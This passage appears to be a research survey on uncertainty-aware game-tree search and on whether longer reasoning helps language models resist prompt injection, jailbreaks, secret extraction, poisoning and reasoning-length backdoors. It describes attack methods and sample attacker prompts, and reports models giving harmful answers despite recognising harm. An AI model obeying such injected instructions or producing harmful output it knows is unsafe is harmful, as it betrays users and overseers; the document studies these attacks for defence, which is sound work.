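Baum and Smith (1997), in *A Bayesian Approach to Relevance in Game Playing*, started from the idea that the purpose of searching a game tree is to protect a program from errors in its evaluation function. Standard programs valued the tree as if the evaluations at the bottom were exact. Baum and Smith instead modelled the evaluator's uncertainty by replacing each of those evaluations with a probability distribution. They could then use the distributions to value the tree and to decide which positions were most worth exploring next.

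Tesauro, Rajan and Segal (2010), in *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, brought this approach to MCTS. Their program starts with a distribution over the possible values of each position at the bottom of the tree and updates it with the results of simulated games. Let $F_i(x)$ be the probability that move $i$ is worth at most $x$. If the moves' values are independent, the distribution for the best of them is

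$$F_{\max}(x) = \prod_i F_i(x).$$

A similar formula gives the minimum at positions where the opponent moves. The search then explores the move with the highest $\mu_i + \sigma_i\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the move's distribution and $N$ is the number of visits to the position.

The researchers tested this on artificial game trees with known values. They counted how many simulated games each method needed before the move it chose was on average 0.01 worse than the best one.

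| Moves per position | Depth of tree | Simulated games needed by UCT | Simulated games needed by Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 480 | 290 |
| 5 | 4 | 7,330 | 2,670 |
| 5 | 5 | more than 1,000,000 | 8,330 |
| 20 | 2 | 13,390 | 3,090 |

The starting distributions were correct in these tests. In tests where they were wrong, the Bayesian search still needed fewer than half as many simulated games as UCT at depth five. It ran about eight times slower per simulated game, but Tesauro and colleagues estimate that it would be at most about twice as slow in Go, where simulating the games takes most of the time.

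The gains depend on the errors being independent. In Go, neighbouring moves tend to share errors, and Tesauro and colleagues say that modelling these correlations is the main obstacle to using their method there. Simple correlation models gave no advantage over UCT.

A search that wrongly assumes its evaluator's errors are independent gives a position too much credit for offering several doubtful moves. Suppose two moves each have an estimated value of 0, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the better move is worth 0.17 on average, because at least one of the two has probably been underrated. If both moves share the same error, the better one is worth 0 on average. In KataGo's ring positions, the same mistake often affects all the doubtful moves.

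Oren and colleagues avoid this assumption in their method, Epistemic MCTS. The network evaluates each new position, and a separate estimator supplies the epistemic error $\sigma_i$ of that value. The search passes both up the tree and averages the errors as well as the values:

$$\sigma_q(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)}\sum_i \sigma_i.$$

Under this rule, if 100 evaluations each have an estimated error of 0.3, their average also has an estimated error of 0.3, rather than the 0.03 it would have if the errors were independent. This upper bound holds even if all the errors are shared, so extra visits to a misjudged family of positions don't create false confidence. However, the individual error estimates must be large enough.

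During training, the search follows the PUCT rule with $Q$ replaced by $Q + \beta\sigma_q$. A positive $\beta$ directs it towards positions where the network's value estimates are more uncertain. Oren and colleagues tested this by having an agent write short programs in a language with a single instruction, with a reward only for a correct program. On the harder task, the shortest known solution is one of about 16 million sequences. Their agent found a correct program after far fewer attempts than standard AlphaZero. It also solved Deep Sea, a grid puzzle in which small penalties discourage the agent from following the only path to the reward, while standard AlphaZero almost never did.

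These gains came from better exploration during training, on tasks without an opponent. Oren and colleagues also warn that an ordinary policy prior can steer the search away from uncertain moves, so they trained a separate prior for exploration. If the prior leads the search to ignore a refutation, a good error estimate might therefore do little to help the search find it.

Greshler and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether such a search can compensate for a network's errors. They trained networks on 150 levels of a maze game, then compared search methods on new levels with the same value estimates. Their best method treats each move's value as a normal distribution and explores the move with the highest upper quantile. The quantile rises as the search visits a position more often, so the search becomes more likely to check moves that have only a small chance of being best.

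Mazes have exact solutions, so the researchers could give the search the true size of every network error, but not its direction. With this information, all their Bayesian methods clearly beat MCTS on new levels. The best method kept its advantage even when the error sizes were wrong by up to 20%. But when the program had to estimate its own errors with an error head or an ensemble, the advantage disappeared.

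The researchers also proved a guarantee for a related method, which explores each line with the probability that it is the best one. Let $D$ be the depth of the tree, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $|\mathcal{Z}|$ the number of moves in the whole tree and $\mathcal{H}(z^*)$ the entropy of the program's initial beliefs about where the best line ends. The expected total loss over $T$ visits is at most

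$$D\,R_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\mathcal{Z}|\,\mathcal{H}(z^*)\,T}.$$

More confident beliefs have lower entropy and give a better bound, but the bound is an average over trees drawn from those same beliefs. An adversary looks for positions where the program's beliefs are confident and wrong, and the bound gives no protection there.

### KataGo's error estimates

KataGo has used a method of this kind since version 1.9.0, released in June 2021, before Wang and colleagues published their attacks. KataGo's developer documentation explains that the network has an error head, which predicts how far the current value estimate $v_t$ will differ from what the search concludes over the next few turns. During self-play, the head learns to predict

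$$\left(v_t - (1-\lambda)\sum_{t'\ge t}\lambda^{t'-t}\,m_{t'}\right)^2,$$

where $m_{t'}$ is the search's value at turn $t'$. On a full-size board $\lambda$ is about 5/6, so the average looks roughly six turns ahead.

The search weights each evaluation roughly in inverse proportion to its predicted error, with a minimum error to limit how much any single evaluation can count. In the earlier example, weights inversely proportional to the error would give an average of about 0.53, compared with 0.65 without weights and 0.45 with inverse-variance weights. The weights also affect the visit counts in the PUCT rule, so an uncertain evaluation counts as only part of a visit.

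The same release increased the exploration constant at positions where the search's evaluations vary widely. Together, the two changes made KataGo about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous release, or about 50 points stronger than that release with its exploration constant tuned. In ordinary play, 50 points is about a third of the gain from doubling the search budget, based on Wang and colleagues' estimate for an older network.

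According to the documentation, the predicted error is low in calm positions, rises during unresolved fights and falls again afterwards. This is useful in normal games, but the predicted error is probably a poor warning of rings, because its training target assumes that the search's own evaluations a few turns later are correct. When the search's win estimate stays high until just before the capture, as it did in many of KataGo's lost games, the measured error is close to zero for most of the attack.

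KataGo also corrects recurring errors in its network's evaluations. It groups positions in the search tree by the locations of the last two moves, the stones around the last move and a few other local features. For each group, it measures the average difference between the network's evaluations and the results of deeper search. It then subtracts 35% of that difference from the network's evaluation of each position in the group. For example, if the network has overrated a group by an average of 1.8, a new evaluation of +0.9 becomes +0.27. The developer measured a gain of 30 to 60 Elo points.

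This correction addresses the shared errors that averaging does not remove. If the search finds the capture of a ring in one branch, it can lower its evaluation of other branches with the same two moves. It cannot make this correction until it has found the capture once.

KataGo also uses the error estimates to improve its policy prior. It trains an additional policy output mainly on positions where the player to move did much better than the network predicted, relative to the predicted error. The search then uses this output's move probabilities for both sides, so it is more likely to explore surprising tactics. The developer credits this with a gain of 40 to 90 Elo points. It could greatly reduce the number of visits needed to find an unlikely refutation, but the network learns which moves are surprisingly good from self-play games, where ring captures were rare.

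The published Elo gains all come from ordinary play. No one appears to have tested KataGo against the cyclic adversary with and without these methods, so we can't tell from its losses whether the methods helped.

### Choosing the final move cautiously

A search should favour uncertain moves while it is still exploring, because examining them may show that they are good. When it has to commit to a move, the opposite policy can make sense. A pessimistic program plays the move with the highest lower confidence bound,

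$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\mu(a) - k\,\sigma(a)\right],$$

where $k$ sets the degree of caution. With $k=1$, a move worth 0.5 with an error of 0.4 scores 0.1. A move worth 0.3 with an error of 0.05 scores 0.25, so the program plays it instead.

In the maze game, Greshler and colleagues found that cautious final choices significantly improved results, although the search in that test had access to the true error sizes. Oren and colleagues suggested using a negative $\beta$ to make the whole search pessimistic, but did not test this.

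Caution could help against the cyclic attack even if the evaluator makes the same error in all the ring positions, because the program could prefer a line that avoids the ring. But an attacker could also exploit that caution. If the attacker can make the move that saves the ring look uncertain, a cautious program may reject it.

### Error estimates under attack

Most experiments on whether error estimates stay reliable under attack use image classifiers. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) made small changes to images to cause mistakes. Monte Carlo dropout classified the altered images more accurately than the other methods but was overconfident when it was wrong. The paper's own method, which trains a network to output its uncertainty directly, assigned high uncertainty to its mistakes. However, the attack was not designed to keep the uncertainty low.

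Dropout can also fail on images that look nothing like the training data. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) found "holes" in dropout's uncertainty estimates, where a network trained on handwritten digits confidently classified meaningless images. Combining several dropout networks closed some of these holes. An ensemble of networks without dropout had more holes than the dropout ensemble.

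Results are worse when the attacker targets the uncertainty estimate itself. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found that attacks designed to make models overconfident could easily manipulate every kind of estimate it tested. Deep ensembles were the least robust, and Monte Carlo dropout tended to be the most robust. The paper leaves attacks that make a model underconfident to future work, and these are the kind that could mislead a pessimistic search.

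A Go adversary can't alter individual inputs as freely as someone editing an image, because it must reach each position through legal moves. But an ensemble may fail in Go even if nobody attacks its uncertainty estimate. Its members disagree only if they make different mistakes, and David Wu found that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudged ring positions as badly as KataGo. An ensemble of these programs would probably agree on the wrong answer and so underestimate its error.

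An ensemble may be more useful if its networks were trained in different ways. The ring attack trained against KataGo's December 2023 network seldom beat the final victim of Tseng and colleagues' arms race, so these two networks might disagree when facing that attack. A new adversary could still attack the ensemble, but it would have to find positions that both networks misjudge.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained an adversary against a search designed to use epistemic uncertainty in this way. The evidence from images and mazes suggests that estimating the errors is the difficult part, since the search used the true error sizes effectively when given them.

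### Replacing estimates with proof

A search can avoid relying on the evaluator by proving results from the rules. MCTS-Solver, a variant of MCTS, does this whenever a line of play reaches the end of the game. A position is a proven win if at least one move leads to a proven loss for the opponent, and a proven loss if every legal move leads to a proven win for the opponent. The search passes these results up the tree and uses them in place of averages, so optimistic evaluations cannot override a proven result, no matter how many there are.

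Against the pass attack, a single visit to the adversary's answering pass would prove that KataGo's own pass loses. The cyclic attack is much harder to handle this way because capturing the ring doesn't end the game. A solver that has to reach the end of the game would seldom get far enough to prove anything.

The program could instead try to prove something smaller, such as that the attacker can capture a particular string. Proof-number search is designed for yes-or-no questions of this kind. For each position it keeps a proof number, which is the smallest number of unresolved positions that would have to turn out in the attacker's favour to prove the capture. It also keeps a disproof number, which is the smallest number that would have to turn out in the defender's favour to rule the capture out. Where the attacker is to move, one successful move is enough, so

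$$\mathrm{pn}(s)=\min_i \mathrm{pn}(s_i), \qquad \mathrm{dn}(s)=\sum_i \mathrm{dn}(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ are the positions after each legal move. Where the defender is to move, the sum and the minimum change places, because the attacker needs an answer to every defence. The search always expands a position that could contribute to the cheapest proof or disproof. It therefore favours forcing lines that leave few replies to check, and it doesn't need a policy prior that might hide the right move.

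Proving a capture can take a lot of computation because the proof must answer every defence. In a nine-move capture where the attacker moves first and last, the defender moves four times. If there are 250 legal replies each time, a proof has to cover $250^4$ lines, or nearly four billion, even if the program already knows the attacker's best moves. Considering only ten replies each time reduces this to 10,000 lines, but the result is a proof only if the program can show that the other replies make no difference. This is difficult to show in Go because of threats elsewhere on the board and the rules against repeating positions. Basic proof-number search also keeps its whole tree in memory.

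Proving a short capture takes far less computation. A five-move capture includes only two defender turns, so with 250 possible replies at each turn, a proof covers 62,500 lines. A separate capture solver might have detected the danger in the game where KataGo still estimated a 99% chance of winning five moves before the capture. But KataGo would need the warning before its last chance to save the ring. Against the strongest adversary, that chance came about eight moves before the capture on average.

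Proving the capture also wouldn't determine who wins, since KataGo sometimes has enough points to win without the ring. The program would still need its network to evaluate the board afterwards, but the network is much more reliable once the ring is gone. There appears to be no published test of this combination against the cyclic adversary.

### Search over a language model's reasoning

A program that searches over a language model's reasoning generates several possible next steps, then uses a value model or a process reward model to score the unfinished reasoning and decide which steps to continue. It has no equivalent of the rules of Go to prove that an intermediate step is correct.

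*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared verifier-guided search with sampling complete solutions independently, using two seven-billion-parameter language models and two sets of mathematics problems. Guided search did better with few samples, but its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and it eventually fell behind. The scoring models sometimes rejected good lines of reasoning that independent sampling would have continued.

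The same researchers proposed a remedy in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025). Their value model gives each unfinished solution a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. The search selects solutions by their chance of being the best in the group, so it can keep one whose score is mediocre but uncertain. With 16 samples per problem, this method produced at least one correct answer for 90.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 85.8% for ordinary guided search. The system would still have to recognise the correct answer among the samples. The researchers acknowledge that the value model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

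*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) estimates uncertainty by running the reward model several times with Monte Carlo dropout. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then decides whether to spend more of the budget on scoring the same reasoning again or on generating new steps. Repeated scoring can reveal disagreement between versions of the reward model, but it can't correct a mistake that all of them make.

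More search can also hurt because of the rule that allocates it. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that the accuracy of an AlphaZero-style search fell on two reasoning tasks as its budget grew. They propose changing how the search selects candidates, in part by using sequential halving, which repeatedly drops the weaker half. The best rule seems to depend on the task, since Greshler and colleagues found that sequential halving did much worse in mazes than their other methods.

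*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* trained a separate model to predict when a process reward model would be unreliable, and generated more alternatives wherever the predicted uncertainty was high. The uncertainty model worked well on new examples similar to its training data. However, using it in the search gave instruction-tuned language models no improvement over the standard method. With reasoning models, results consistently got worse as the compute budget grew.

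According to the paper, this happens because a larger search reaches more unusual reasoning steps, including some that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and the uncertainty model is unreliable on the same steps. These experiments had no attacker. The search itself found inputs that exposed the errors of both models, because it selected for high scores.

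## When longer reasoning makes language models harder to attack

The usual way to make a neural network resist attacks is adversarial training, in which developers train it on attacked inputs. In its standard form, this means looking for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} L\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output, $L$ measures the error and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of changes an attacker might make to the input. The developers have to choose $\mathcal{T}$ in advance, and attackers can then look for something outside it, as Tseng and colleagues did when they found new ring attacks on the retrained KataGo.

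In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues published the first large study of whether longer reasoning alone could let a language model resist attacks it had not been trained against. They found large benefits on tasks with clear rules, but tests of newer models in 2026 have given mixed results.

### Tasks with a clear right answer

The researchers ran o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning effort. They separately varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attacking prompt or the number of attempts, and measured how often the attacks succeeded for each combination.

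Most of the tasks were chosen because they leave no doubt about whether an attack worked. In the arithmetic tasks, the prompt tells the model to ignore everything between two tags, and the attacker can write anything there except the closing tag. The problem after the tags is a sum or product of two-digit numbers (four-digit, according to the chart captions) or a harder question from the MATH benchmark. The attacker tries to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7. The three kinds of problem and three goals give nine versions of the test.

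The rule-following test uses some of OpenAI's rules for its models, all of them easy to recognise when broken, and lets the attacker send the model any text. The web test, the one with the planted word "COMPROMISED", uses questions that are hard for GPT-4 to answer from memory but easy with the right page. The researchers changed that page only by injecting one or more instructions. A neural network graded the web test answers, and its grades always matched those of human graders.

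### Results by type of attack

The simplest attack fills the untrusted part of the prompt with examples whose answer is the one the attacker wants. Language models tend to continue patterns, so more examples make the attack stronger. In the arithmetic tasks, longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more.

Attack success did not always fall steadily as reasoning increased. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by 7, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then succeeded less often as it increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think that at the lowest levels the model did too little computation to carry out the attacker's instructions in full. A small increase in reasoning can therefore make a model easier to attack,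 even on a task where a large increase protects it.

In a test with an automated attacker, a smaller reasoning model wrote an attack, received a description of how the target had responded and tried again, up to 25 times. In one prompt, it claimed that a system error had set all answers to 42. In another, it redefined "ignore" to mean overriding earlier instructions, and a third was just a list of the numbers from 1 to 41. More reasoning by the target again reduced the attacker's success rate on arithmetic and rule-following tasks.

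The arithmetic charts for this attack may exaggerate the benefit. They plot the target's total computation over a series of attempts, which ended at the first success. A series with no success runs for all 25 attempts, so it uses more computation even if the model doesn't reason longer about each prompt. Unless the researchers corrected for this, it explains some of the association between more computation and fewer successes.

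The strongest attacker in the study could see inside the model. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The attacker inserted lists of its own, known as soft tokens, which need not correspond to any word. It adjusted the soft tokens $e$ to maximise

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(r_i,\tilde y_i \mid x_i,e\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a training problem, $r_i$ is a chain of thought that the model had produced for it and $\tilde y_i$ is the answer the attacker wanted. The researchers then tried the soft tokens on new problems. No ordinary user can mount this attack, but it gives some idea of what a very powerful attacker could do.

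More reasoning helped against soft tokens in nearly all the tasks. The model had most trouble when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. However, the attack succeeded almost every time with enough unrestricted soft tokens. Optimisation had made some of them more than a thousand times the size of a normal embedding, so the researchers also tested soft tokens limited to normal size. Extra reasoning helped against these too, but enough of them still worked well at the highest levels of reasoning tested.

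With web pages, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings as the model reasoned more, although adding more copies of the instruction made the attack stronger. A second version gave the model a series of web results and placed the attack in the last one. The success rate again approached zero with enough reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues also tested requests that break OpenAI's content policies, using 60 harmful requests and 35 known jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. They applied every jailbreak to each request and averaged the safety scores of the worst tenth of the responses, which approximates an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best for each request. The score improved almost steadily with more reasoning, but it gave little protection when an automated attacker could reword the requests freely.

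### Forty human attackers

The trial with human attackers used 40 experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. They tried to make o1-preview break its policies on erotic content, illegal behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The researchers tested five levels of reasoning in random order, and the attackers didn't know which level the model was using. The attackers had to find 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers also tested each level on the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other four.

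| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Replayed prompts that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level roughly doubled the attackers' work. With 20 successes at each level, the true ratio could be from about 1.1 to 3.7, if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. The three middle levels are too close together to rank. More reasoning slowed the attackers, but they still reached their target of 20 successful prompts at every level.

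The replay results are harder to interpret because each level faced a different set of prompts. Prompts replayed at the lowest level had all beaten the model when it reasoned more, while those replayed at the highest level had beaten it only when it reasoned less. If prompts that beat a longer-reasoning model are generally stronger, the fall from 36% to 19% overstates how much the extra reasoning helped. Replaying the same 100 prompts at all five levels would have avoided this problem.

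### Recognising which instructions count

Zaremba and colleagues think that extra reasoning helps a model apply rules it already has to cases unlike those in its training. In one of their examples, the attacker's text contains 22 problems followed by instructions to answer 42. In its chain of thought, the model describes the layout of the prompt and considers answering 42, then notes that the demand for 42 is in the text between the tags, which it should ignore. It answers the final question separately, correctly multiplying 66 by 53 to get 3,498.

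One selected example can't show that this kind of checking causes the improvement. Longer reasoning makes these models more accurate in general, so attacks might succeed less often because the models make fewer mistakes of every kind.

The arithmetic results are evidence against that simpler explanation. An attack counts as a success only if the model gives the exact answer the attacker wanted, so eliminating ordinary arithmetic mistakes would barely change the success rate. To multiply the correct answer by 7, the model first has to solve the problem, so better arithmetic should help the attacker. This may well be why the attack becomes more successful at low levels of reasoning. The later decline needs another explanation, most likely that the model has begun to follow the instruction about the tags.

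The researchers also consider the charge of "safetywashing", or presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety. They reply that more capable models have tended to be less robust on similar datasets. This shows that training larger, more capable models does not automatically make them more robust, though it doesn't show what changes when one model reasons for longer.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measured recognition more directly. The study split harmful requests into pieces and scattered them through a long text, so the model had to combine the pieces to see what the user wanted. It tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at three levels of reasoning effort. As effort increased, the share of cases where the model failed to identify the harm fell from 72.7% to 21.7% and then 13.0%, while its rate of safe responses rose from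 7% to 60% and then 76%. Extra effort helped the larger gpt-oss-120b most when combining the pieces required the most demanding reasoning.

These results support the idea that reasoning helps a model recognise what it is being asked to do. But recognising the harm in this test is itself a difficult reasoning problem, so the test can't separate better judgement about safety from better reasoning in general.

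Checking should also fail if the model has learned something false or sees a corrupted version of the input. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned a model's training data to make the model insert advertisements, and the attack succeeded about 80% of the time regardless of the reasoning budget. A second attack, which taught the model mistaken concepts, weakened as the budget rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens but recovered at 4,096 and above. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning did not help Claude classify attacked images when it relied on another model's corrupted descriptions of them.

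### Open models with a forced budget

OpenAI's paper does not explain in detail how the models spend more computation, and outsiders could not inspect the models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (The lead researcher is Tong Wu, not KataGo's creator David Wu.) The models came from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families, and some were versions of R1 with extra safety training.

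Wu and colleagues controlled the length of reasoning with a method called budget forcing. When the model reaches its budget, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:". If the model starts to end its reasoning early, the program replaces the marker with "Wait," so that the model continues. The method doesn't change the model's weights, and the budget can be any number of tokens. They used budgets from 100 to 16,000.

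The prompt injection tests used a dataset called SEP. Each example contains a main instruction and some data to work on, and the data includes a hidden, unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. The secret extraction tests used attacks from TensorTrust, where the prompt contains a secret key and a hostile user tries to make the model reveal it.

| Test of QwQ-32B | Attacks resisted with 100 tokens | With 16,000 tokens | Change in successful attacks |
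|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | about 35% | about 75% | from 65% to 25% |
| Secret extraction | about 60% | about 80% | from 40% to 20% |

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, became clearly harder to attack when it reasoned for longer. Most of the other models also improved on both tests, as long as the attacker could not see their reasoning. Resistance to openly harmful requests barely changed.

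Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to explicit instructions in their prompts, such as one telling the model not to follow any other instructions in the data. A longer reasoning budget gives the model more chance to notice and apply this rule. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but the main experiments do not test it by comparing prompts with and without the rule. If this explanation is right, extra reasoning should help much less when the rule is removed.

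The smallest budget, 100 tokens, may also make the improvement look larger than it would be in normal use. A model trained to reason at length may be only partway through reading the task when the program forces it to answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model finish a normal chain of thought rather than reason for longer than usual.

The formula used earlier for Go can be applied here by treating each attack as a game between attacker and model. Going from 100 to 16,000 tokens doubles the budget about 7.3 times. QwQ-32B gained about 41 Elo points per doubling against injected instructions and 23 against secret extraction. The undefended KataGo gained about 40 per doubling against the cyclic adversary. Tokens and visits are very different units, so the close match is a coincidence. Still, the rate of improvement regarded as disappointing in Go is similar to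 one regarded as encouraging in language models. KataGo's adversary began with a win rate of 97%, so it still won most of its games after KataGo improved at this rate.

### Attack rates in 2026

Independent tests published in 2026 are less favourable to reasoning. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections, first against GPT-5-nano and then against two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. It then tested the trained attacker against Terra at three levels of reasoning effort on AgentDyn, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

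| Terra's reasoning effort | Single attempts that succeeded | Cases where at least one of ten attempts succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Extra reasoning effort reduced the attacker's success rate by only about a tenth. The rate did not clearly decline on tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub, where it was 30.6%, 29.2% and 31.4% across effort levels. The effect was larger on tasks in the messaging service Slack, from another benchmark, AgentDojo, where success on a single attempt fell from 63.1% to 51.4%. The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each effort level, so an attacker trained against high effort might have done better at that level.

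*RedPhys* (2026) found the opposite effect in Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Over 400 cases, turning reasoning on raised the success rate of injected instructions from 54.6% to 66.8% at medium effort and 66.5% at high effort. The success rate of attacks through images barely changed. The model's output averaged 76 tokens without reasoning, 1,958 at medium effort and 2,080 at high effort, so the test mainly compares reasoning with no reasoning. One possible explanation for the rise is that extra computation first helps the model carry out the attacker's instructions, as Zaremba and colleagues saw at low budgets. The study didn't test this explanation, and its results don't show whether a much longer chain of thought would have reversed the rise.

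Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed comparisons from a leading laboratory. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, gives attack success rates with and without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional filters that protect its products.

| Model and setting | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing the web |
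|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 with thinking | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 without thinking | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5 with thinking | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Sonnet 5 without thinking | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |
| Opus 5 with thinking | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Opus 5 without thinking | 0.41% | 0.39% | 4.30% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in four of the nine comparisons and raised it in five, though most of the differences were small. When Opus 5 operated a computer, for example, all the successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios.

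The two largest differences are both for Opus 4.8, but they go in opposite directions. In coding, thinking reduced the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once from 38 to 23 out of 40. In web browsing, it increased the number from 60 to 81 out of 129. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

The attacks may explain part of the contrast between coding and web browsing. In coding, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had learned from earlier models and transferred it to the newer ones. In web browsing, professional red-teamers wrote the attacks. If attackers develop their prompts mainly against a model with thinking on, or mainly with it off, the model will tend to look weaker in that setting. To measure the effect of thinking fairly, an attacker would have to start afresh in each setting and make the same effort.

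Changes between models mattered much more than the thinking setting. With thinking on, the attack success rate in web browsing fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat, and then to 3.70% for Opus 5. Filters outside the model also had a large effect. Anthropic's strongest set, which checks incoming material for injected instructions and blocks dangerous actions, reduced the web browsing rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.08%, with or without thinking.

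Comparisons like these are still uncommon. VentureBeat points out that the only prompt-injection result in OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 is a robustness score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Anthropic tests its Mythos models only with thinking on, so the results can't show what effect thinking has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it reports.

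## When longer reasoning does not help, or helps the attacker

Extra reasoning protected models best when the prompt stated a clear rule and only the final answer counted. When the rule is vague, attacks can succeed at any reasoning budget, and a longer chain of thought can give an attacker something to exploit.

### Harmful requests and unclear rules

In one test by Zaremba and colleagues, an automated attacker could reword a harmful request in any way that might still draw out relevant information. A grading model then compared the answer with the original request. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. In another test, the researchers put harmful requests into the past tense and added many examples of a model complying. This attack succeeded at most 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the same attack in the present tense, and more reasoning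 did not seem to help.

The researchers blame the grading rather than the models. An attacker usually begins by removing signs of bad intent from the request, and the model's policy may allow it to answer what remains. The grader still counts this as a failure because the answer is relevant to the original request. In one of their examples, the model described common forms of plagiarism in general terms, and the grader marked this as help with wrongdoing.

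If they are right, the measured success rate at reasoning budget $c$ is

$$S(c) = m + (1-m)\,f(c),$$

where $m$ is the share of attempts in which the grader marks a permitted answer as harmful, and $f(c)$ is the chance that the model really breaks its policy in the others. More reasoning can reduce $f$ but not $m$. With $m$ at 20%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would record at least one success 89% of the time, even against a model that never broke its policy.

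Two other results from the study support this explanation. When the attacker could only apply known jailbreaks to a fixed set of harmful requests, scores from the StrongREJECT grader did improve with more reasoning. In the trial with human attackers, expert judges decided whether each answer broke OpenAI's policies, so the grading should have matched the rules the model had learned. Those attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level of reasoning as at the lowest. The support is indirect, because the trial used different attackers and requests. A direct test would have the same experts regrade the automated attacker's successes at every level of reasoning.

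Someone seeking dangerous information may still get it from a model that follows its policy perfectly, if the policy has a loophole. Zaremba and colleagues compare the policy to a law and the model to a judge. More time to reason may help the model apply the policy more reliably, but it can't close the loophole.

Wu and colleagues found no clear benefit from longer reasoning even when harmful requests were not reworded. They sent 450 such requests from 45 categories directly to open models, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests whether its reasoning budget was 100 tokens or 16,000. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are inherently ambiguous, so a model has no clear rule to apply when it reasons for longer. A simpler possible explanation is that these requests came without instructions about what to refuse, whereas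 the prompts in the injection and secret extraction tests, where reasoning did help, spelled this out.

Ambiguity cannot explain every failure of this kind. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested open reasoning models on 313 plainly harmful requests. The models correctly called 95–99% of the requests unsafe when asked to judge their safety, but produced harmful answers to 60–95% of them when given the requests directly.

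### Making a model think too little or too much

A defender can request a certain amount of reasoning, but the model determines how much it does, and an attacker can influence that amount. In what Zaremba and colleagues call the "think less" attack, they gave models 64 examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted, along with text that discouraged long reasoning. Against o1-mini, this worked much better than the examples alone, and the model used much less computation. The attack had far less effect on o1-preview, though the researchers warn that other wording might have worked.

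An attack that makes the model reason less is fairly easy to notice, because the defender can monitor how much the model reasons and flag unusually short cases. The researchers also checked whether their other attacks had worked this way, and mostly they had not. The amount of reasoning usually stayed about the same under attack and sometimes increased.

An attacker who can influence training can shorten reasoning more reliably. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) planted a hidden trigger in open models, including some from the DeepSeek R1 family. The models reasoned normally until the trigger appeared in the input, then answered immediately. The attack requires retraining the model, so it mainly threatens people who download altered models from strangers.

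Other attacks make a model reason for too long. *OverThink* (2025) describes how an outsider can add an irrelevant decoy problem to material that a model will read. A problem that is easy for people can be a better decoy than a hard one. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a simple Sudoku, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper suggests that a model explores and backtracks for longer when it can check its own steps, as it can in Sudoku.

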